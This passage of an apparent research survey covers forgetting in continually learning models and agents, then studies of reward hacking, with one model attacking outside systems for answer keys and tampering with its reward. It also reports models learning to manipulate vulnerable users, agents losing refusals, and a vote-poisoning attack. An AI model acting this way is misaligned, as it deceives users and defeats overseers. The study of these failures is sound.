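Forgetting is 70 − 50 = 20 points on A and 65 − 62 = 3 points on B. The model has had no chance to forget C, so the average over A and B, 11.5 points, is the fairer summary. Score-then-update evaluation would miss both losses because it records only the scores just before training on each task, which are 40%, 35% and 40%.

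The definition can miss temporary losses. C fell from 50% to 40% before the model trained on it, and its later rise to 75% hides the drop, but anyone who needed C in the meantime had a worse model than the original. Noise also inflates the measure, because the best of several scores is usually high partly by luck. If an unchanged model takes three independent tests with a standard error of 7 points each, the better of its first two scores will exceed the last by about 4 points on average, and the model will appear to have forgotten that much.

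### Why learning from its own attempts helps a model remember

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either demonstrations or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, tried dozens of settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The GRPO models improved at the new task and lost little of their old ability. The supervised models lost more of it the better they became at the new task, most steeply when trained on mathematics.

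The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, the average over the original model's answers of

ln(original probability of the answer ÷ new probability of the answer)

A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34 to 58% in the image network, depending on how it was measured.

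A question with two correct answers shows why reinforcement learning changes a model less than training on demonstrations does. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer a probability of 40%, the other 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. Reinforcement learning can succeed by moving probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones while keeping their ratio the same, which gives 80% and 20%. Demonstrations that always use the rarer answer push its probability toward 100%. The divergence from the new model to the old is ln 2 = 0.69 in the first case and approaches ln 10 = 2.3 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the fully correct model with the smallest divergence in this direction. Divergence from the old model to the new predicts forgetting best, but in the image network the two directions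 were almost equally good predictors.

Further tests showed that the training data mattered more than the algorithm. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, worked about as well as GRPO. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, after ruling out other features of the algorithms. However, Shenfeld and colleagues did not study learning from attempts by earlier versions of the model, which are what a replay buffer contains.

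Supervised fine-tuning may also look worse than it should because its settings were poorly chosen. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on tool use. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points, or one of the 97 test questions, but preserved 9.27 points more of its older abilities. When they trained a model on science and then on tool use, the settings from earlier work gave a final tool-use score of 64.26% but badly damaged its performance on science. Gentler settings for the second task let it learn both. Joshi and colleagues conclude that retention doesn't require on-policy data. Poor tuning may not explain all of Shenfeld and colleagues' result, since they also compared many settings, though on a smaller model.

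An operator has to find the gentler settings before using them. Joshi and colleagues choose settings by testing each trained model on both the new task and a set of older abilities, including refusal of harmful requests. They also train for two epochs. A company could run such trials on logged data, but not within a strict single pass.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old skills either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read images and text on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. They chose recent tasks that were unfamiliar to the models, and ordinary reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. Penalizing divergence on the current task did not prevent the forgetting, and it slowed new learning.

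They argue that the divergence that matters is the one on the old tasks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, responses have up to *H* tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token on the old task, then

loss of success on the old task ≤ √(*H* × *D* ÷ 2)

With *H* = 200 and *D* = 0.0001, success can fall by at most 10 points. A stream learner that has discarded its old tasks cannot measure *D* directly. It can use divergence on a new task instead, but only when the new and old tasks are similar. This may explain why divergence on the new task worked well for Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained each model on a single task, but failed over a varied sequence of tasks.

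Luo and colleagues therefore record which weights moved most during each task and penalize later changes to them. They report less forgetting and little extra computation. The method assumes that the old task is most sensitive to the weights that moved most. That assumption deserves some caution, because in Shenfeld and colleagues' image network, weight changes adjusted for sensitivity explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

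### Adapters and rehearsal

Training a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but users interact with the model and adapter together, and that combination can still forget. In fine-tuning experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, models with adapters lost about as much general ability as fully fine-tuned models. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when trained on one task after another, but this stability depended on combining LoRA with on-policy reinforcement learning and a large pretrained model. LoRA alone is therefore weak protection against forgetting, although the operator can still remove the adapter.

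Rehearsal mixes old examples into new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and notes that a language model can generate similar text when the original data is unavailable. Such text could protect the abilities a model had at release, but an operator would also need examples of what the model has learned from users since then to protect that learning. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of filling the replay buffer with fixed reference answers, because these are off-policy and lose the advantage described above.

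In *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept a rehearsal memory of only five examples. As data arrived, they compressed each batch of 50 new texts into five synthetic ones whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the real texts. They then combined these with the previous five and compressed the ten back to five. They wanted the original model, fine-tuned on this memory, to behave as if it had trained on all the data so far.

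Across five text-classification datasets, this gave an average accuracy over the stream of about 73.6%, compared with 67.0% for the best method that keeps five real examples. But compressing 1,000 texts to five took 640 seconds, or 448 if the software first picked 50 at random, while selecting five real texts took about five seconds.

These results don't show that the memory prevents forgetting, because each stream came from a single dataset and the model learned much the same thing from new texts as from old ones. The merging rule gives recent data more weight. If all the gradients have equal length and every compression is perfect, each merge halves the influence of everything already in memory. After ten steps, the first batch contributes 1/512 of the total, or about 0.2%. If a stream moved from one subject to another, the first subject would almost disappear from the memory. Pakdamansavoji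 and colleagues also tried weighting old and new data in proportion to their amounts. This worked slightly worse on their streams, but it might work better than the merging rule on a stream whose subject changes.

| Remedy | Main cost | Fit with a strict single pass |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | Fresh attempts from the model | Fits with one attempt per task, which rules out GRPO |
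| Gentler training settings | Trial runs and tests of old abilities | The updates fit, but the trial runs do not |
| LoRA adapter | Little extra memory, with uncertain protection | Fits |
| Penalty on changing important weights | A copy of the earlier weights and a record of where each task ends | Fits |
| Rehearsal from stored examples | Storage, extra updates and retention of user data | Breaks it |
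| Rehearsal from synthetic examples | Minutes of computing for each 1,000 texts | Discards the real texts, but trains repeatedly on a summary of them |

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation) but took longer to learn the task.

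### Frozen weights, overwritten notes

An agent with frozen weights does not forget through weight updates, but it can still lose what it has written down. Research on such agents in streams goes back at least to *StreamBench*, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether an agent improves over a sequence of inputs and feedback. More recent work also measures what the agent loses as the stream continues.

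Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, ran Gemini 3.6 Flash through four streams of database queries, tool use and simulated science experiments. Each stream had two to four blocks of 50 tasks. The agent learned from success or failure and did not know when a new block began. After each block, they tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream. The table shows averages over the four streams, in percentage points relative to the agent before it had learned anything:

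| Method | Where experience goes | Gain after own block | Loss during other blocks | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Separate notes, one retrieved per task | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | One prompt shared by all tasks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, files and program code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The loss column combines drops below the starting score before a block begins with drops after the block ends. Chen and colleagues measure the later drops by comparing the final score with the score at the end of the block, rather than with the best past score. Differences of a point or two may be chance, since 400 attempts at a success rate near 50% have a standard error of up to 2.5 points.

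The largest losses were much greater than that. In one stream, the first block contained requests with missing details that the agent had to ask the user for. The second block used the same tools and similar wording but supplied every detail, and penalized needless questions. GEPA first learned to make the agent ask, which gained 15.5 points, then rewrote the prompt so that the agent acted without asking. Afterward the agent asked for details on 11.2% of incomplete requests, down from 29.8%, and only 2.5 points of the gain remained.

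ReasoningBank kept its old notes but often retrieved the wrong ones. By the end of the same stream, for 52% of the incomplete requests it retrieved a note from the block where asking was wrong, and its gain on incomplete requests had fallen from 12.5 to 4.5 points. It retrieves notes by similarity of wording, and requests of the same kind were worded no more alike than requests of different kinds.

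Lack of space in the prompt also caused forgetting. In a longer stream, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034 when tool-use tasks arrived, and a 4-point gain on one database disappeared by the end. In a different stream, it added new sections below the old ones, and there was no forgetting. The software had no rule that determined whether it condensed the old sections or added to them.

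*AgentStream* examines such interference more broadly, though it measures the gain over the unchanged model and does not retest earlier tasks. It tests five ways of storing experience with three models on three kinds of stream, drawn from six benchmarks of 50 tasks each. Of 135 runs, 44 scored below the unchanged model. The average gain was 1.37 points when each benchmark had its own store of experience, 0.75 when one store was used for all the benchmarks in sequence, and 0.90 when their tasks were shuffled together. GPT-5.4, the weakest of the three models on these tasks, scored below its unchanged version on average in all three arrangements, perhaps because it had too few successes to learn from.

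An agent's stored instructions can grow without improving its performance. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on prediction markets and security challenges, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing the tasks. The stored instructions grew in all 16 runs, but four runs did worse overall than the unchanged agent. The best system raised accuracy on the markets from 22.2% to 80.9%.

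Three of the four failures were on the markets, where declining to trade counts as an error. One method, SkillOS, went from 19.6 points ahead of the unchanged agent to 20.7 points behind as the share of markets it traded fell from 47.2% to 3.5%. Over the whole stream, it was right on about 89% of the markets it traded, compared with 70% for the unchanged agent, and it made more simulated money. The agent had become too cautious to use its knowledge. Measuring accuracy only on attempted tasks would have hidden this failure, so an operator also needs to track how often an agent declines.

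Stopping the updates prevents further overwriting but lets the notes go out of date. When Liu and colleagues froze the instructions partway through and replayed the later tasks, the frozen versions fell further behind the evolving ones as the tasks changed more (correlation −0.53). Each method had only one recorded run per stream, so another run might rank the methods differently.

### Repairing the damage

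An operator who saves copies can reverse either kind of loss, but restoring old weights also removes everything learned since. In the three-task example, restoring the weights saved after A would return A to 70% but reduce B to 35% and C to 45%. An operator can repair text more selectively, for example by putting the seven database sections back into GEPA's prompt and leaving the tool-use advice in place. This wouldn't settle the conflict over asking questions, because the agent needs both rules and has to recognize which one applies.

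Keeping separate versions raises the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues stored several versions of the instructions and had a language model choose one for each task. On the security challenges, the best choice in hindsight would have beaten a single fixed version by 37.5 points. The language model's choices beat the fixed version there and on the markets, but scored 5.2 points below it on a third stream, which consisted of event forecasts. Some answers in that stream had leaked to the agents. Using separate LoRA adapters for different tasks would also require choosing among them.

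Text is also easier to inspect than weights. Chen and colleagues could trace a lost gain to the edit that removed a rule, whereas finding the same loss in the weights requires testing the model's behavior or analyzing its internal components. But reading the text does not reveal all its effects. After two blocks of database tasks, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to explore and verify before answering, which seems sensible. The prompt lowered success by 6.8 points on incomplete requests, which the agent had not yet trained on, because the agent looked things up when it should have asked the user.

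Task order affects both models that learn by updating their weights and agents that learn by storing experience as text. Mixing tasks helps the models because examples of every task keep returning, which works like rehearsal. Its effect on the agents depends on how they store their experience. When Chen and colleagues shuffled four groups of tasks together, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 to 0.9 points, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. *AgentStream* reports a similar split. ACE, which like GEPA builds up advice in the prompt, gained 2.26 points when the tasks came in sequence but lost 1.26 when they were shuffled. A method that revises prompts, skills and memory together lost 0.86 points in sequence and gained 1.01 when shuffled.

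Published evidence on order effects is still incomplete. *AgentStream* shuffled the tasks within each benchmark but always kept the benchmarks in the same order, and Joshi and colleagues' example of sequential training goes only from science to tool use. Neither shows what would happen if the subjects came in the opposite order, and in a deployed system the users determine the order.

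## Experiments on models that learn from their own outcomes

A model that learns from its own attempts partly determines its training data. Its behavior affects which outcomes it gets, the outcomes determine the update, and the update changes its later behavior. If a coding model sometimes rereads its code before submitting, and the code it rereads passes the tests more often, training makes it reread more often. The loop reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can reinforce cheating as easily as good habits. Performative prediction concerns a wider loop, in which the model also changes the world that supplies its data.

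The behavior that the loop strengthens depends on who or what judges the model's output. An external test, such as a program that runs the model's code, is independent of the model's opinion, but it checks only what its designers thought to check. A user's reaction can cover anything the user notices, but it measures whether the user was pleased, and people can be pleased by wrong answers or vote dishonestly. A model can also judge its own work as often as the operator likes without using the interaction budget, but it may accept the same mistakes it tends to make.

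Researchers have tested all three kinds of verdict. Most of these experiments use repeated training or agents whose weights stay fixed, so their results only partly apply to a model that learns in a single pass.

### How a rare shortcut takes over

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose that with probability *p* a coding model takes a shortcut, such as writing code that handles only the cases in the tests, and otherwise attempts the full task. Full attempts pass the grader 50% of the time and shortcuts pass 80% of the time, so the average pass rate is 0.5 + 0.3*p*.

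Let a single number *z*, called a logit, control the probability through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A small increase in *z* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. Policy-gradient methods move *z* in proportion to its effect on the average reward, so with step size η the expected update is

change in *z* = 0.3 × η × *p*(1 − *p*)

When the shortcut is rare, the model seldom tries it and so seldom learns that it pays. With a step size of 1, the expected change is 0.003 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.075 at *p* = 0.5, which is 25 times as large. If we treat the updates as continuous, *p* grows at the rate 0.3*p*²(1 − *p*)², and the number of updates needed to get from a starting probability *p*₀ to 0.5 is

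[1/*p*₀ − 1/(1 − *p*₀) + 2 ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀)] ÷ 0.3

From *p*₀ = 0.01, this gives about 360 updates:

| Updates | Attempts that use the shortcut | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 50.4% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 50.7% |
| 300 | 7% | 52.1% |
| 360 | 50% | 65% |
| 400 | 89% | 76.6% |

An operator who checks every 100 updates would find the shortcut in 7% of attempts at one check and 89% at the next. Earlier checks give little warning, because small rates are hard to tell apart. The operator would have to inspect about 1,200 attempts at each check for a rise from 1% to 2% to be twice its standard error. The pass rate doesn't help either, because it barely moves for 300 updates and then climbs steeply, which looks like a breakthrough in learning.

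Finding one example of a shortcut is much easier than measuring the shortcut's growth. If 1% of attempts use it, an inspector who can recognize it has a 95% chance of finding at least one example in a sample of 300. Early monitoring should therefore look for individual shortcuts that earn a reward, and the operator should repair the grader as soon as one is found. Slowing a shortcut's growth also gives the operator more time to find it. A shortcut that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes about 3,400 updates to reach half of them, and halving its advantage over honest work doubles that time.

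The calculation uses average updates, and a learner with one attempt per task would follow a much more erratic path. At a rate of 1%, the shortcut has a 37% chance of never appearing in a stream of 100 tasks. If it appears and passes, an update that compares the reward of 1 with an average of 0.5 raises *z* by about 0.5 and *p* from 1% to 1.6%. A rare shortcut could therefore easily stay rare throughout a short simulated deployment.

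### Shortcuts in coding runs

Reward hacking also happens in products, as Cursor found when it trained on its users' reactions, but researchers can count it in laboratory runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion weights solved programming problems. In one environment, the model could write its own test function, which the grader ran. In the other, the prompt showed some of the tests, and the model could hard-code the answers. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half the attempts use the shortcut.

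Some models that often hacked before training took much longer to reach onset than models that hardly hacked at all. The same model also reached onset at very different times under different training settings, and even in repeated runs with the same settings. The one-logit example therefore describes the shape of a takeover better than its timing. It leaves out how the honest success rate changes during training and how far a trick learned on one problem spreads to others.

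Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem, as one would expect if it first has to find the shortcut by chance. If the model uses the shortcut in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one use, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Ordering the problems from easy to hard, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions to the hard problems are too rare to compete with the shortcut. In GRPO, which their runs used, a passing attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass. A cheating attempt that is the only one of 16 to pass gets an advantage of +3.9, but if seven honest attempts also pass, all eight get +1.

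Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks logits like *z* for each problem and learns how reinforcing a behavior on one problem changes it on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset in the larger one under eight unseen training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. They also used the simulator to help choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. Models trained in these orders also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset.

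Each of these runs trained repeatedly on fewer than 1,000 problems, with roughly 60,000 attempts in total. The operator of a deployed model can't choose a safer order for its tasks. Whether a trick spreads from one problem to others also matters even more in a stream than it did in these runs. A learner that never returns to a problem gains nothing from a trick that works only on that problem, but it can benefit from one that works on most tasks, such as replacing the tests. In the hard-coding environment, ordinary wrong solutions that passed only the visible tests were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. An operator who monitored only the most common early failure would have missed it.

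Shortcuts also differ in when they appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training runs that score answers against a written rubric. Models tended to exploit the grader's preferences for a certain tone or wording early in training, and self-praise emerged later. The paper measures a shortcut's onset by combining its frequency with the gap between the training reward and a cleaner reward for the same answers. The gap is the more practical warning sign for a deployed model that is still learning, because it can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Measuring it requires a second, better grader, but the operator could apply that grader to only a sample of attempts.

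### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Reward hacking can cause problems beyond bad code. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to cheat, and its misbehavior extended well beyond the training tasks. In simulated security exercises, it attacked outside systems to get an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model they started from never made an unauthorized attack.

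The same model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or no misbehavior likely to earn a high reward. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. This limits the damage but makes the problem hard to detect, because many ordinary behavioral tests have no visible grader. Comparing the model with its starting version also does not show how much of the change came from the hacking and how much from the rest of a large training run.

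In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic result with four open models: Olmo 7B and 32B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. To separate the effect of the loopholes from that of the rest of the training, they gave control versions the same training with the loopholes closed. Some models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that told the models not to use them. Others had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes.

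With the information in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the overall rate of misaligned answers was only 4.0 to 6.4% even in the worst runs. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. In one run, Olmo 7B gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time overall and 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but its control had also become more misaligned. With both the prompt and the documents, misalignment rose significantly in three models and fell significantly in GPT-OSS 120B.

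The documents also raised misalignment in two of the models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating wasn't the only cause. These experiments show that learned cheating can spread to unrelated behavior, but not that it usually does. Both studies used many rounds of reinforcement learning, and Golechha and colleagues mostly tested their models just after cheating had peaked. A long stream could bring a model to that point. Neither study tested whether a few rewarded shortcuts in a short stream have any wider effect.

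### Models that judge their own work

A model that judges its own answers has no external grader to exploit, but it can train on its own errors. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how close this training comes to training on known correct answers. They used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, each with exactly one correct solution. The model wrote several solutions and then, given different instructions, judged each one several times. Training raised the probability of solutions it had accepted relative to those it had rejected. In a second version, the model also used its own criticism to revise rejected solutions, and training favored revisions that the model judged to have fixed the mistake.

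The table shows accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people after one round of training on puzzles with two or three. The column for the model's own verdicts gives the best result from four settings for how many judgments had to agree.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
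| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judged training on these puzzles needs a starting accuracy of about 30%. Below that, the errors in the model's verdicts outweigh the information in them. The smallest model got worse in three of the four settings. A weak model has little to learn from because many of its pairs of an accepted and a rejected solution contain two wrong solutions. Suppose that a model accepts 70% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones, and that all puzzles are equally hard. Then 83% of the pairs contain two wrong solutions at 8% accuracy, compared with 46% at 31% accuracy.

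The 30% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from comparing models that started at 7.8% and 31.0%, with none in between. Qi and colleagues also note that other researchers have improved models with as few as 1.5 billion weights using similar methods, so the minimum probably depends on the task and the model family.

With more training on its own verdicts, the four-billion-weight model reached 44.1% after three rounds and 44.8% when harder puzzles followed easier ones. Qi and colleagues report that self-judged training still falls 8 to 13 points short of training on true answers. That range compares every self-judged method with the best result from true answers, 53.3%, which took two stages of training. When each kind of training gets a single round, the gap is 5.9 points. The 12-billion-weight model almost closed the gap when it revised its solutions.

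Self-judged training mostly made models more consistent. It raised the chance that a single attempt was correct but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct. It also helped less on problems without easily checked answers. After training on a broad set of reasoning problems, the four-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on a mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on word problems about tables.

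Qi and colleagues trained in rounds on stored solutions, not on a stream. A streaming learner could still judge each attempt many times, since this requires no further contact with the user. But it couldn't tell from its own verdicts whether it was accurate enough to benefit, and a model below the minimum accuracy might get worse while appearing to improve by its own verdicts. An occasional external check would help. The four-billion-weight model reached 53.3% when a stage with true answers followed a self-judged stage, the same as when both stages used true answers. The self-judged training therefore did no lasting harm there, and an operator may not need a true answer for every task.

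### Safety after self-training

Models can become less safe even if none of their training tasks is harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after several kinds of self-training. In one, called Absolute-Zero, models with 7 or 14 billion weights invented programming tasks and solved them, and a program checked the results. In another, a 70-billion-weight model trained on planning tasks in invented environments. After training, all these models gave fewer safe responses on benchmarks of harmful requests and risky situations. A 7-billion-weight agent that operates a computer also stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

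Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero for 200 updates and tested two models every ten updates. The share of safe responses fell gradually, unlike the sudden rise of the shortcut in the worked example. A gradual loss is easier to catch, as long as the operator keeps testing for it. Repairing the loss was harder, since extra safety training after self-training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. That model started from a base version, which had not gone through the usual training as an assistant, so this result doesn't show how much refusal training a finished product would lose.

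*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), by contrast, reports that reinforcement learning on externally checked answers improved reasoning while preserving safety. Absolute-Zero also uses an external check, so such a check isn't enough by itself to preserve safety. Unlike the other system, Absolute-Zero generates its own tasks, which may take it further from the situations its developers prepared it for. The two results don't show whether this or something else, such as the starting model, explains the disagreement.

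Learning can also make a model safer. In Fallah and colleagues' single-pass adversarial stream, self-distillation made a model much better at keeping its operator's rules. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a deployed model that learns by changing its weights. Its feedback was about keeping the rules, so the model was being trained for safety, whereas the reward in Absolute-Zero concerned only programming.

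Shao and colleagues trained their models repeatedly, but Absolute-Zero keeps inventing new tasks, so the loss of safety probably doesn't depend on repeating the same examples. A streaming learner could suffer the same gradual loss if its outcome signal covers only task success. Mixing in scored tests of refusal would reward the learner for preserving that behavior. Such tests interrupt the stream of user tasks, but they don't require repeated contact with users.

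### Harmless experience in agents with fixed weights

Agents that only keep notes can also become less safe. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model solved software problems in three rounds and wrote down strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. It successfully wrote such code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate to 66.9%.

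Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, investigated the cause with seven models. The agents collected experience only from harmless web or household tasks, then faced harmful requests. On three safety benchmarks, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the agent carried out) rose in all 21 comparisons. To check whether longer prompts were responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with equally long general instructions. These are the attack success rates on a benchmark for web agents, for the five models in this test:

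| Model | Without experience | With experience | With an equally long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused nearly all of the increase. Notes from successful tasks describe how to act and contain few examples of when to stop, so they make an agent more likely to carry out whatever it is asked to do. Retrieving more notes at once made the agent less safe, although each note was harmless. The attack success rate rose early and did not come back down, and it kept rising in runs of more than 800 steps.

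Part of the increase reflects greater ability instead of less caution. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 17% of these cases on the web benchmark, and 18 to 39% on the household benchmark, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, and without them the agent had been safe only because it failed.

A deployed agent will also receive harmful requests, and its notes about refusing them can help it resist later ones. When Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the experience, notes about refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, even alongside notes about harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. Suppose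 that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that refusal notes stop the agent from carrying out 10% of harmful requests but make 5% of ordinary tasks fail. Over 100,000 requests, the notes would prevent 10 harmful actions and cause almost 5,000 ordinary failures. That would be sensible for an agent that controls dangerous equipment, but not for one that organizes photographs.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied lasting changes to a personal assistant's instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistant worked with a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and other records. It first handled ordinary requests and could revise itself after feedback. The researchers then switched off further revision and gave it tasks that it could complete safely, but where a recent change might mislead it. In one case, the assistant had revised a tool to remove private details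 only on request instead of by default.

Revised agents failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests and unrevised agents failed none, but this comparison exaggerates the danger because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the revised agent would fail and the unrevised agent would pass. Across all the candidate tests generated in the search, revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and unrevised agents failed 833 (24%). Only the revised agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unrevised agent failed in 242. Revision therefore raised the overall failure rate by about eight percentage points, but it made the agent safer in many individual cases. These rates may not reflect ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

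Revision also made the agents more useful. In the 720 selected tests, revised agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for unrevised agents. Das and colleagues then trained a monitor to read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, before the model acted. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs from revised tools, because the fault may be in the tool's code and may not appear in the agent's reasoning.

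None of the agents in these experiments changed its weights, so the numbers don't transfer to a model that trains on its experience. The underlying problem may still carry over, because successful attempts at ordinary tasks contain few refusals, whether they are stored as notes or in a replay buffer. Seeing each example only once does not remove this imbalance, since the agents of Zhao and colleagues became less safe while each note was still new. As with forgetting, though, a bad note would be easier to remove than a bad weight update.

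### Learning from users' approval

User reactions can suddenly change an agent's behavior. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent with fixed weights kept a record of its conversations and ratings for 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had come to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe responses rose sharply. Each check tested only ten queries, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the records include the conversation that preceded it.

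*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar pattern over repeated interactions. Initially well-behaved agents drifted toward breaking a rule when breaking it earned more than keeping it, and the behavior spread among agents that could imitate each other. Training the agents beforehand with reinforcement learning for alignment gave only limited protection.

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models on simulated users' reactions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to such behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest.

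Manipulation can raise a model's average approval if the model targets only vulnerable users. Suppose that manipulation raises approval by 50 points among the vulnerable 2% of users and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. Manipulating everyone would lower average approval by 8.8 points, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by 1 point. The operator would then see a slight improvement in ratings, and a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable user.

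Williams and Carroll trained repeatedly with simulated users, who supply far more consistent feedback than real people. A model trained on 100 conversations in a single pass would encounter about two vulnerable users, probably too few for it to learn to recognize them. A popular service has enough vulnerable users to supply thousands of similar examples, even if it never repeats a conversation.

Users can also exploit the loop. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change a model's behavior for everyone, using only prompts and votes on its answers. Because a model's responses vary randomly, it sometimes produces an answer the attacker wants. The attacker votes for that answer, and later training on the votes makes it more likely. Hillel and colleagues used this attack to teach the model false facts and fake financial news, and to make it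 more likely to write insecure code.

One person's votes can have this much influence because there may be few other votes on the same subject. Twenty votes are a tiny share of a million, but if they are the only ones about an invented company, they are the model's only evidence about it. Limiting each user's share of the total would therefore be weak protection. The operator would also need to find claims that only one account supports, or check new facts against another source.

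Hillel and colleagues attacked preference tuning, which trains on collected votes, so their result doesn't measure how strongly a single vote would affect a streaming learner. Later updates might erase a false claim that appeared only once in training. But an operator who collects votes in batches can compare user accounts before training on them, while a model that updates after every vote may repeat the claim to other users before anyone checks.

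## Products that retrain on their users' reactions

Cursor trains two of the models in its code editor on users' reactions. Tab suggests the next small edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Most developers release a new language model every few months, but Cursor has reported updating each of these several times a day. Most public information about the two systems comes from Cursor's staff. Cursor has since announced that SpaceX acquired it.

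### Learning when to suggest nothing

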